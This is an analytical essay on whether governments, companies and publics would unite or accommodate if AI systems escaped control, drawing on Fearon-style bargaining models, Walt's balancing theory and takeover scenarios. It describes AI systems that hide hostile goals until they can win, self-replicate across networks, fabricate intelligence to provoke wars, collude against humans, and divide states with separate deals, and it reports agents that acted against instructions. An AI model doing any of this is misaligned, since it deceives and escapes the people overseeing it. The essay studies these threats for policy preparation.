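# Whether people and states would cooperate if humans lost control of AI systems

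## The question and the terms it needs

A loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Most writing on the subject is about how to prevent this. A smaller body of work covers what people would do once it had begun: whether rival governments would act together, whether companies and officials would help them, and whether some people would side with the AI systems or wait.

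Suppose that an AI system has copied itself into computer networks in several countries. The United States and China can each clear their own networks, but copies that survive in either country, or in a third, can spread back to the rest, so no country can remove the system alone. As Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to such incidents, governments would then have to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. Violating sovereignty could start a conflict between states while the AI system is still running. A government could also guard its most important networks and leave the rest of the work to others, or it could find the system useful and let it stay.

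### Degrees of loss of control

The definition in the opening sentence follows Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers. They found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Five months later, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers this a loss of control, as Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

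Whether he is right depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read broadly, that wording covers many ordinary malfunctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct the system but had no trouble regaining control.

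To sort such cases, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it easily. The wiped database belongs here. So does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues draw the upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they adapt from a US government risk assessment of 2011, and they do not count anything below it as loss of control.
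- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one of them an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The other four scenarios all end in human extinction.

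Stix and colleagues use the same figure for economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. They think this is roughly fair for their 12 scenarios, but it leaves no place for an AI system that does little visible damage and that nobody can remove. This gap matters for cooperation because governments might well tolerate such a system.

Gruetzemacher divides the cases by whether control can be regained. If regaining it would be extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system and then remove it. If regaining it is impossible, no response will help, and only earlier preparation could have made a difference. Besides extinction, Gruetzemacher allows for impossible cases in which humanity survives but is permanently worse off, for instance because it has been marginalized and no longer runs the world.

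Which of the two cases people think they are in probably affects who would fight. People who think they can still win have a reason to accept the losses that fighting would bring. People who think they have already lost may prefer whatever terms they can get. During an incident, nobody could be sure which case applied, and a government that did not want to pay for a shutdown could claim that it was too late.

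Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between adversarial and accidental loss of control. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against human control on purpose. In an accidental case, control fails for structural reasons, for example because many AI agents react to one another faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, and deliberate, escalating measures against an adversary, which can adapt to what its opponents do. An adversary might also offer people a side to join, which an accident does not.

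### A sudden attack and a slow loss of influence

The discussion so far suggests an event with a clear beginning. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive picture, in which a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. She contrasts it with an accumulative picture, in which smaller disruptions to politics, markets and public trust weaken a society over time, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The accumulative path can therefore also end in a crisis, but by then the institutions that would have organised a response are already weak.

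Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" for a related process in which, over years, critical sectors come to depend on AI systems, people lose the skills to do without them, and oversight decays. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) treats such a loss of influence as a danger in its own right. Nobody would experience it as an attack, because each step can be an ordinary decision about costs, as when a ministry lets an AI system draft its budget and then stops training people who could draft one. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost.

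In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from getting what they need. Control is also relative to its holder, so one group can keep it in the same situation where another loses it.

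The second consequence requires a distinction between two terms. An *AI takeover* is a loss of control in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over humanity. *Power concentration* is a small group of people gaining control that others can no longer check, here with the help of AI. The small group would gain control in the second case and lose it in the first, but the two might feel much the same to most of the public, who would lose control over decisions about their lives in both. An appeal to defend "human control" would therefore carry less weight with people who had already lost their share of it to other people.

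### Who has to choose, and between what

*Resistance* means bearing costs to contain, shut down or defeat an AI system that acts against human interests. *Accommodation* means tolerating such a system, bargaining with it or helping it, in return for safety or advantage. People and states can also do neither and leave others to bear the costs of resistance. The table illustrates each choice for the groups whose conduct would matter most.

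| Group | Resist | Accommodate | Stay out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival states | Shut down networks at home and share findings with each other | Tolerate the system in return for military or economic help | Protect their own networks only |
| AI companies | Switch off a profitable model and open its records to investigators | Keep the model running and hide the problem | Treat it as a competitor's problem |
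| Officials and soldiers | Carry out a costly shutdown order | Give the system access or protection | Wait for clearer orders |
| Workers | Refuse to maintain the system's machines | Maintain them for pay | Carry on with unrelated work |
| The wider public | Put up with blackouts and lost services | Defend the system or do what it asks | Ignore the dispute |

These groups depend on one another. A president can order a shutdown, but engineers have to carry it out and the public has to endure its effects. Gruetzemacher expects that the most drastic containment measures would affect billions of people through failures in medical, food and water supplies. Some citizens would then have more to fear in the short run from their government's response than from the AI system, and it would be odd to call them all collaborators for objecting.

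Accommodation also has motives other than fear and profit. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe less human control over AI would be good, and people whose emotional attachment to AI systems may lead them to seek the removal of restrictions on ethical grounds. How common these motives are is very uncertain.

### Free riding and the assurance problem

Suppose now that everyone wants the AI system gone. Cooperation can still fail, in two different ways.

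*Free riding* means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. Suppose two countries have the same AI system in their networks, and each can run a clean-up that costs it $3 billion and prevents $2 billion of damage in each country. If both do it, each spends $3 billion to avoid $4 billion of damage. But a country that skips its own clean-up saves $3 billion and suffers only $2 billion more damage, whatever the other does. Both are therefore tempted to skip it, and if both do, the system stays in their networks.

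In an *assurance problem*, each party would cooperate if it were confident that the others would. The example becomes one if the clean-up works only when both countries carry it out in the same week, because otherwise copies return across the border. The clean-up still costs each country $3 billion, and joint success now saves each $5 billion. If both act, each is $2 billion better off, so neither has a reason to cheat. A country that acts alone loses $3 billion and gains nothing. A country should therefore act only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to act. Two governments that both want to cooperate may fail to act because each doubts the other.

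To prevent free riding, the parties need some way to reward contributors or punish shirkers, whereas an assurance problem may need only good information, for example from inspectors in each other's data centres or a public commitment that would be damaging to break. The opening case could be either type, depending on whether a partial clean-up does any good, and governments might not know whether it does when they have to decide.

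The AI system itself could change the countries' incentives. If it can offer one country something worth more than that country's share of the joint success, even perfect trust between the two governments will not be enough to secure cooperation.

### Reagan's alien threat

A popular intuition holds that a threat to everyone would bring everyone together. Ronald Reagan expressed the best-known version in an address to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987 (Reagan Library 1987). He said that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if humanity faced an alien threat from another world. He was making a point about war rather than a forecast. His next sentences asked whether an alien force was already present, and named war and the threat of war as that force.

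The intuition depends on the threat being visible, as an invasion fleet would be. A slow capture would not be visible, and even an abrupt incident raises the problem of attribution, or establishing who or what caused an attack and whether anyone intended it. A government that finds an intruder in its military networks may well suspect its rival first.

It also assumes that everyone regards the threat as shared. People can agree that AI is dangerous and still suspect one another's reasons for saying so. After a warning from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that the warning should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A Chinese official who sees American warnings as such cover has a reason to discount them, whatever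 the technical facts. However, Stix and colleagues point out that a strict loss of control could begin in one country and would affect all of them, so every state has a selfish interest in what happens elsewhere.

Finally, Reagan's scenario leaves out separate deals. His aliens threaten everyone alike and offer nobody better terms. An AI system that could communicate and had something to trade might offer safety to one government, or money to one company. People can also make deals with each other at others' expense. In the forum post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, Brit applies Reagan's remark to advanced AI and suspects that strong countries would unite by overriding the rights of weaker ones. For example, if the United States needed China and Russia for an agreement on AI, it might stop pressing them over Taiwan and Ukraine, whose people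 would then have little reason to feel that humanity had united.

Reagan's own dealings with the Soviet Union fit the intuition only in part, because the shared danger of nuclear war produced a narrow agreement while other disputes continued. In 1986 he told the Assembly that the two governments had acknowledged "deep and abiding differences" and resolved to work together on reducing nuclear arms (Reagan Library, 1986). By his 1987 address they had agreed in principle on a treaty to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons, six years after he first proposed it. In the same address he attacked the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and accused Moscow of undercutting diplomacy in the Persian Gulf.

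In the same address, Reagan quoted Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General of the United Nations, who had compared the organisation to neighbours forming their own fire brigade because no fire department existed. This image suits the problem better because neighbours in a volunteer brigade have to buy the equipment and turn out at night, and some will be tempted to stay in bed.

### Why the evidence is indirect

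No AI takeover has happened, so the evidence on how people and states would behave during one comes from situations that resemble it in some respects. Arguments and written scenarios can trace how a response might unfold, but their writers choose the ending. Formal models show which choices follow from the interests that the modeler assumes. In crisis exercises, experienced officials make decisions under pressure but do not bear the consequences. Laboratory experiments use real incentives, but these are usually small, and the participants are strangers rather than governments. Surveys record what people say they would support before they have had to give anything up for it.

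History includes both sacrifices and betrayals by rivals who faced a common danger. These cases are only loosely comparable to a loss of control of AI, because an AI system could bargain, unlike a disease, and copy itself, unlike a human enemy. The only evidence involving actual AI systems acting outside their operators' intentions comes from the incidents of 2026 and the talks between the United States and China that followed. Those incidents were far milder than the loss of control considered here, and no government had to decide whether to fight an AI system or come to terms with it.

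## Arguments and written scenarios about whether people would unite

The simplest argument that states would unite is that their leaders want to survive. A leader who believed that an AI system would kill everyone would gain nothing by refusing to cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international ban on building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and they think that anyone who expects a nation to defect is imagining a leader who does not understand the threat.

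Such a leader might see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. At those odds he would take the gamble unless he thought extinction was at least 19 times as bad as winning would be good. Yudkowsky and Soares think death is almost certain, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and a few other powers believed this too, and made clear that they would treat any attempt to build one as a threat to their lives, even a sceptical government would probably not defy them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the coalition might have to use military force.

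Their precedents support a weaker claim than this. They point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them. But they also argue that building superintelligence is itself the fatal act, so states would have to refrain from building it, which North Korea did not do with nuclear weapons. They also cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, which is evidence that a strong state will use force to stop a weaker one from arming. It is much less clear who would use force against the United States or China.

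The argument also holds only if leaders believe it, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede may never happen. It concerns a ban that governments would agree before humans lost control of any AI system. After a loss of control, the same reasoning would favour fighting only if leaders were sure that the system would kill everyone, because a leader who thought it might spare those who helped it could have reason to help.

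### A crisis as an opening

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) do not expect argument to persuade leaders. As they saw it in March 2026, the United States had no incentive to restrain its AI industry through treaties, and China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential models. They think rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore, and they count losing control of an AI system among the crises that could make it possible. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the officials and companies that normally block them.

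Arguments about whether people would unite draw on several earlier disasters. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments agreed to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. When banks failed around the world in 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency lending, and governments later created the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet governments built little or nothing lasting to deal with similar threats.

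Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference to the conditions of each crisis. In 2008 all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the panic spread, and the institutions that had to respond already existed. During the pandemic, governments disputed where the disease came from and blamed one another, and expertise became a partisan matter.

A loss of control could easily resemble the pandemic in these respects. If a company in one country had built the system, everyone else would have someone to blame, and a country that suffered less than its rival might see an advantage in waiting. Wilkinson and colleagues also find no international institution well suited to managing a global AI crisis. They cite the ransomware WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain reformed its crisis response afterwards, but the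 attack led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction.

Most of the agreements in these cases also came after the worst danger had passed. That timing would be good enough for a *warning event*, a harmful but survivable AI incident that could change what people believe and do. In a loss of control, governments would have to cooperate while the system was still running. Central banks cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis, but they did not face an opponent trying to divide them, as governments might if they lost control of an AI system.

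### An opponent that can wait

In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity if they wanted to and coordinated with one another. He thinks systems of roughly human ability could do it, whereas many earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that invents unbeatable weapons.

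He starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the company that trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much computing power training would take, but even if it were ten times too high, there would still be tens of millions of skilled workers who could act together.

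Karnofsky compares these systems to a population that hates its government. Such a population mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks and keeps working until it sees a chance to rise together. The AI systems would likewise mostly behave well while companies put them in charge of more and more. People would notice occasional incidents but not give up a profitable technology because of them.

He also expects some humans to help the AI systems, just as conquerors have often found local allies. Some would help because the systems had deceived or threatened them, and others because the systems had promised, perhaps sincerely, to treat them better once in charge. A government might make a deal to protect the systems on its territory. The systems could then become too dangerous to attack lightly, as many small countries are today, while outsiders still disagreed about what the systems intended.

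Much of Karnofsky's argument depends on the assumption that the AI systems coordinate without the assurance problem that humans face. Some people object that AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. He replies that this would not help if the systems preferred to work together against humans. If they did not, some of them might expose or fight the others. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a scenario closer to this second possibility, in which three American companies are within a month of one another in the AI race.

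Even without an uprising, humans could lose their ability to act. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people could not later reverse this because the AI workers would be doing almost everything, would not want to give it up, and could stop people from taking it back. In that scenario, people would have little power to act even if they were united.

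### Whether warning events would change much

People who expect humanity to unite often assume that a smaller disaster will first convince everyone of the danger. Soares has confidence in leaders who understand the threat, but he doubts that events would make leaders understand it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI, with the test being whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible to study them.

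He thought this should have been far easier than restraining AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and he saw few people with a stake in the research apart from the scientists doing it. Enormous economic interests, by contrast, favour rapid AI development. Yet by October 2022 he judged that campaigners for sensible policy had achieved "approximately nothing".

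Readers who replied to Soares thought that he was drawing too much from one case. One listed threats that the US government had taken seriously, some of them before any disaster had occurred:

- the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001
- the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened to disrupt computers at the start of the year 2000
- poorly guarded weapons in the former Soviet Union, which the Nunn–Lugar programme paid to secure or dismantle
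- asteroids that might hit the Earth, which astronomers now track.

Another reader, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, came away thinking that the government was easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that he considers AI harder than any problem governments have solved, so they would need to do better than they ever had.

The case of gain-of-function research may also be weaker evidence than it seems. People who doubted that such research was connected to the pandemic had no reason to treat the pandemic as a warning about it. The failure to act might therefore reflect disagreement about the cause more than unwillingness to address a known one. The Y2K bug was easier in this respect because engineers knew what the fault was, when it would occur and how to fix it. People would know none of these things about an AI system that had caused harm and then stopped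 showing any activity.

The writer Gwern thinks disagreement about the cause is inherent in the idea of a warning. A comment on the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes his remark, made after the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug with an easy patch. By contrast, the post's author was alarmed on first seeing a computer talk, but only after years of working out what such an event would mean. On this view, the effect of a warning event depends mostly on what people have thought through beforehand.

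A more dramatic event would convince more people but might leave less time to act. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another forum post, defines a convincing warning shot as an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. One researcher told its author that an AI system taking control of a data centre would change their mind. The author thinks this would probably be too late. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that medium-sized warnings might never come, because companies that are good at correcting small failures would also prevent the medium-sized ones that might have alarmed governments.

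These worries are about whether a warning event would help. Many people used to doubt that one would occur at all, expecting AI systems to seem fine until shortly before people lost control. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption is weaker than it was, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven. It also argues that ambiguous incidents deserve the most preparation and that almost nobody is preparing for them. The incidents of 2026 have since provided real cases to argue about.

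Warning events could also make governments less likely to cooperate. After seeing how much damage an AI system can do, a defence ministry might conclude that the technology is powerful and that it needs more of it, particularly if it suspects that a rival has concluded the same.

### Five steps to a united response

Much of this disagreement is about different stages of the same process. For states to unite against an AI system, someone has to detect it and governments have to agree about the cause. They must then accept the losses that acting would bring, have the means to act, and finish in time. The table matches these steps to the doubts above.

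| Step | What it requires | A reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Someone finds that an AI system is acting against human interests | Karnofsky expects such systems to behave well until they can win |
| Shared belief about the cause | Rival governments blame the AI system and not each other | Wilkinson and colleagues found that disputed origins hampered cooperation over COVID-19 |
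| Willingness to pay | Governments accept blackouts, lost profits or a lost lead | Soares saw no ban on risky research even after a pandemic |
| Ability to act | People can still shut the system down or do without it | Christiano told AXRP that delegation to AI could become irreversible |
| Enough time | All this happens before the system is too strong | The author of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* fears that convincing evidence comes too late |

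Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about self-preservation covers only the step from shared belief to willingness to cooperate. Someone could accept it and still expect states to fail to detect a loss of control or to run out of time to respond.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives the chance of a united response only if success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. For example, if each step had a 60 per cent chance of success and this condition held, the chance of a united response would be about 8 per cent (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078).

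Now suppose that half of the possible incidents are blatant and half are subtle. In a blatant incident each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, and in a subtle one each has a 30 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 60 per cent. But blatant incidents are three times as likely to be detected, so once people have detected one, there is a 75 per cent chance that it is blatant. This raises the chance of shared belief from 60 to 75 per cent. Each further success makes it more likely that the incident is a blatant one, and the chances at the remaining steps rise too. Using these conditional probabilities, the multiplication becomes:

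0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.88 × 0.89 ≈ 0.30

The chance of a united response is now about 30 per cent, nearly four times the first result, although the average chance at each step has not changed. Nearly all of that chance comes from the blatant incidents, since the chance for subtle ones is only about 0.25 per cent.

The connection between steps can also lower the figure. If an AI system stays hidden until it is ready to win, the incidents people are most likely to notice are the ones they have the least time to stop. An adversary might also target the weakest step, for example by encouraging two governments to blame each other. The chain does not describe every way of stopping an AI system. If all its copies were in one country, that country's government could shut it down without other countries' help.

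### Who notices, resists and helps in the written scenarios

Written scenarios describe particular people and decisions instead of giving probabilities. Christiano's *What failure looks like* contains two connected stories. In the gradual one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or lower reported crime, until people can no longer steer their own societies. In the sudden one, AI systems make themselves useful because this gains them influence, then stop cooperating once humans would be unable to recover from the result.

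AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story's two endings diverge when a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a system that may be working against the company. In Clymer's (2025) *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, a system called U3 secretly gains control of its maker's computers, spreads to rival states and uses fabricated intelligence to provoke a war between major powers.

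The suspicion becomes most widely known in AI 2027. A weaker AI system that monitors Agent-4 finds the first signs, researchers at OpenBrain write a memo about them, and a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Clymer's safety researchers have much less evidence. A few of them suspect that U3's goals have changed, but their tests find nothing wrong, and they have little time to persuade anyone. In Christiano's gradual story, people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but there is no clear moment when they come to agree on it. Even informed people have real grounds to doubt that anything is wrong, because for a while everyone is getting richer.

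Resistance comes closest to succeeding in AI 2027. After the leak, European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. But the committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. China's leader fears both American power and the AI systems, and he later offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks, but their president thinks the United States is winning. His decision to continue is enough to prevent the pause that many other governments want.

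In Christiano's gradual story, some states slow down and soon fall behind economically and militarily. A commenter on his post objects that his wording hides the role of armed force. The commenter argues that AI systems with the wrong goals would control armies of robots, and people could not fight back even if united. In Clymer's scenario, governments keep resisting after war and engineered diseases have brought down much of society, but by then they are too weak to win.

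Few of the people who help the AI systems in these scenarios mean to betray anyone. The intelligence services of Israel, Russia and China take in copies of U3 because they want a valuable American technology. Officials in AI 2027 spend hours a day consulting Agent-5, Agent-4's successor, because it gives better advice than their staff, and workers build its factories because the pay is excellent. The scenario deliberately limits Agent-5's powers of persuasion to very good lobbying. Christiano expects many people to sympathise with AI systems, so that even a final catastrophe might be hard to tell from an ordinary conflict. In most of these cases the helpers do not know what they are helping, so their behaviour does not show how many people would knowingly side with an AI system against humanity.

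Competition between the United States and China gives people in two of the stories a reason not to stop. If OpenEye, the company that built U3, discovered how far the system had spread, it would need nearly six months to clean its computers. Clymer thinks it would probably refuse, because its American competitors are four months behind and a Chinese one is seven months behind. In AI 2027, US officials worry that an escaped AI system might ally with a foreign adversary for protection, but they also ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres. Later, Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI system agree to support each other's interests against the humans, though their governments have reached no such agreement with each other. Agent-5 then persuades American commanders to give it more military power by describing the weapons China is building, and China's AI systems make the same case in Beijing. In the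 ending where the race continues, nearly everyone dies in 2030. Christiano, writing in 2019, expects any state that slows down to suffer for it, though he does not single out the two countries.

These stories show that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is. It might seem absurd for a government to shelter a hostile AI system, but Clymer describes a sequence of steps leading there in which each government acts from an ordinary motive. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", and one of his readers worried that a vivid story would lead people to forget about the other dangers. Clymer says that his story is not a prediction and that his guesses are "probably wildly off". He set U3's turn against its makers in March 2026, which has now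 passed.

The stories agree with one another, but this is also weak evidence. All three writers or teams set out to describe a failure, and Clymer lists conversations with Kokotajlo among his inspirations. Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They found the other ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point. In that ending, the company establishes that Agent-4 is working against it and shuts it down.

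The same team has since written a much more hopeful story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway AI development, and the deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The team presents this as what should happen, and the story may be as coherent as their earlier work. But the two governments make their deal while people are still in control, so the story shows how rivals might prevent a loss of control but not whether they could unite during one.

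## Models of rival states choosing to resist or accommodate

Political scientists use formal models to explain why states fight when they could make a deal. Most of these models have only two parties, but a loss of control would involve at least three: an AI system and two governments that distrust each other.

### Why there is usually a deal that beats war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what stops states from reaching an agreement instead of fighting. War is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or power it ends in.

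In his example, two states bargain over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

In the general version, A and B divide something whose total value is 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. War is worth p − a to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers to let A have any share smaller than p + b. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies in the range

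(p − a, p + b)

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so such a deal exists whenever fighting has any cost. Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. He thinks the second assumption usually holds, because states can add money to a deal or link it to another dispute.

He finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both states in the example are certain that they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Honest talks would clear up the mistake, but each state can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer the deal to war, but at least one would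 later have a reason to break it.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model can therefore be used to identify what would make a settlement with an AI system harder to reach, but not to forecast whether the two sides would reach one.

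### Why a deal with an AI system could fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what their opponents will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. Goldstein excludes much stronger systems because they would have as little need to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants. Under the formula, an AI system that was certain to win would accept no share below 1 − a, so humanity could keep at most a, the amount the system would lose by fighting, which might be close to zero.

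Goldstein expects three problems to be unusually severe when AI systems have roughly human power. The first is information. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from an AI benchmark score, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. If both sides were equally unsure, they could still reach a deal. But they might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who regard AI systems as docile tools might be certain of their own victory. Fearon attributes this sort of disagreement to the limits of the parties' reasoning rather than a lack of shared facts. If he is right, exchanging information would do less to resolve it.

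The second problem is that the balance of power would shift. Suppose that humanity has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, that war would permanently destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and that the winner would keep the rest for two years. War is worth 0.56 a year to humanity, or 1.12 in total. Suppose also that the AI system would be certain to win next year. Even if it gave humanity everything this year, which is worth 1, it could demand everything back next year, and humanity would gain nothing by refusing. Humanity would therefore get at most 1 by waiting, so it does better by attacking now. The AI system could promise restraint to avoid the attack, but nothing would hold it to the promise.

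Goldstein expects sudden jumps in ability to be the most dangerous, because the two sides can adjust a bargain step by step only when power shifts gradually. Some of the issues they would be most likely to negotiate would also change the balance of power. An AI system would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off-switch, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

The third problem would make a war harder to limit once it had begun. Human enemies often observe limits that both recognise without discussing them, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as an assurance problem, in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both observe limits and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side observes them, it gets nothing and the other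 gets 0.3. A side should therefore expect to do better by observing limits only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to observe them too. An AI system might have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for its restraint, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

His proposals follow from this diagnosis:

- Better tests of what AI systems can do, and war games about conflict with them, would bring the two sides' estimates closer together.
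- Limits on how fast AI systems improve, and especially on their improving one another, would reduce the shifts in power.
- A physical territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, would create a border that both sides could recognise. So might a published list that matched each human city with a computing cluster.
- Property rights and trade would make peace more valuable to AI systems, and citizenship or a democratic government of their own might make them less likely to fight.

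Some of these measures could make it harder for governments to act together. An AI system that owned property and traded freely would have more to offer any government willing to shelter it. Goldstein also suggests that the international community could commit to intervene if AI systems rebelled in a weak state, but that would require governments to cooperate, which is in doubt.

### An AI system that can settle with one state

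Goldstein's bargaining model has humanity on one side and AI on the other. The following example extends it to two rival states, with invented numbers.

An AI system and two states are in dispute over goods worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. If the states fight together, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning and share the proceeds equally, so each expects 32 and the AI system expects 16. If one state stays out, the other has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 24 and the AI system expects 56.

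Keeping one state out of the war is therefore worth 40 to the AI system. It could promise that state 35 and still expect 21 for itself, more than the 16 it would get from fighting both. The state would also gain, since it would get only 32 from fighting alongside its rival.

The AI system could also concede less by offering 25 to each state. A state that expects its rival to fight should refuse, because fighting together is worth 32 to each. But a state that expects its rival to accept should accept too, because it would get only 24 from fighting alone. If both accept, there is no war and the AI system keeps 50. If the states bargained as one, they would refuse any total below 64, leaving the AI system with at most 36. In this case the AI system gains from the states' distrust of each other without having to offer either of them more than it would get from their alliance.

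Both offers depend on the AI system keeping its word. After defeating one state, it would face only the other and could take back what it had promised. A government that foresaw this should turn down the separate deal. Goldstein fears that this commitment problem could cause war between AI and humanity, but it would also help hold a human alliance together. This effect would be much weaker if the AI system delivered something in advance, such as a weapon design that the government could check and keep.

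Secrecy would make matters worse for the states. Fearon lists the intentions of third states among the things a government may know and its opponent may not. In this case, each government would also have to guess whether its supposed partner was already negotiating with the AI system.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Human conquerors have often tried to divide their opponents, and scholars of international relations have long argued about how well this works. *Balancing* means joining others against the strongest threat, and *bandwagoning* means joining that threat. Walt (1985) argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that balancing is safer, because allying with a dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". A state that helps the strongest side win may have nobody left to protect it afterwards.

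In Walt's theory, how threatening a state appears depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. He expects states to balance against a threat mainly when they are strong, allies are available, and the outcome is still in doubt.

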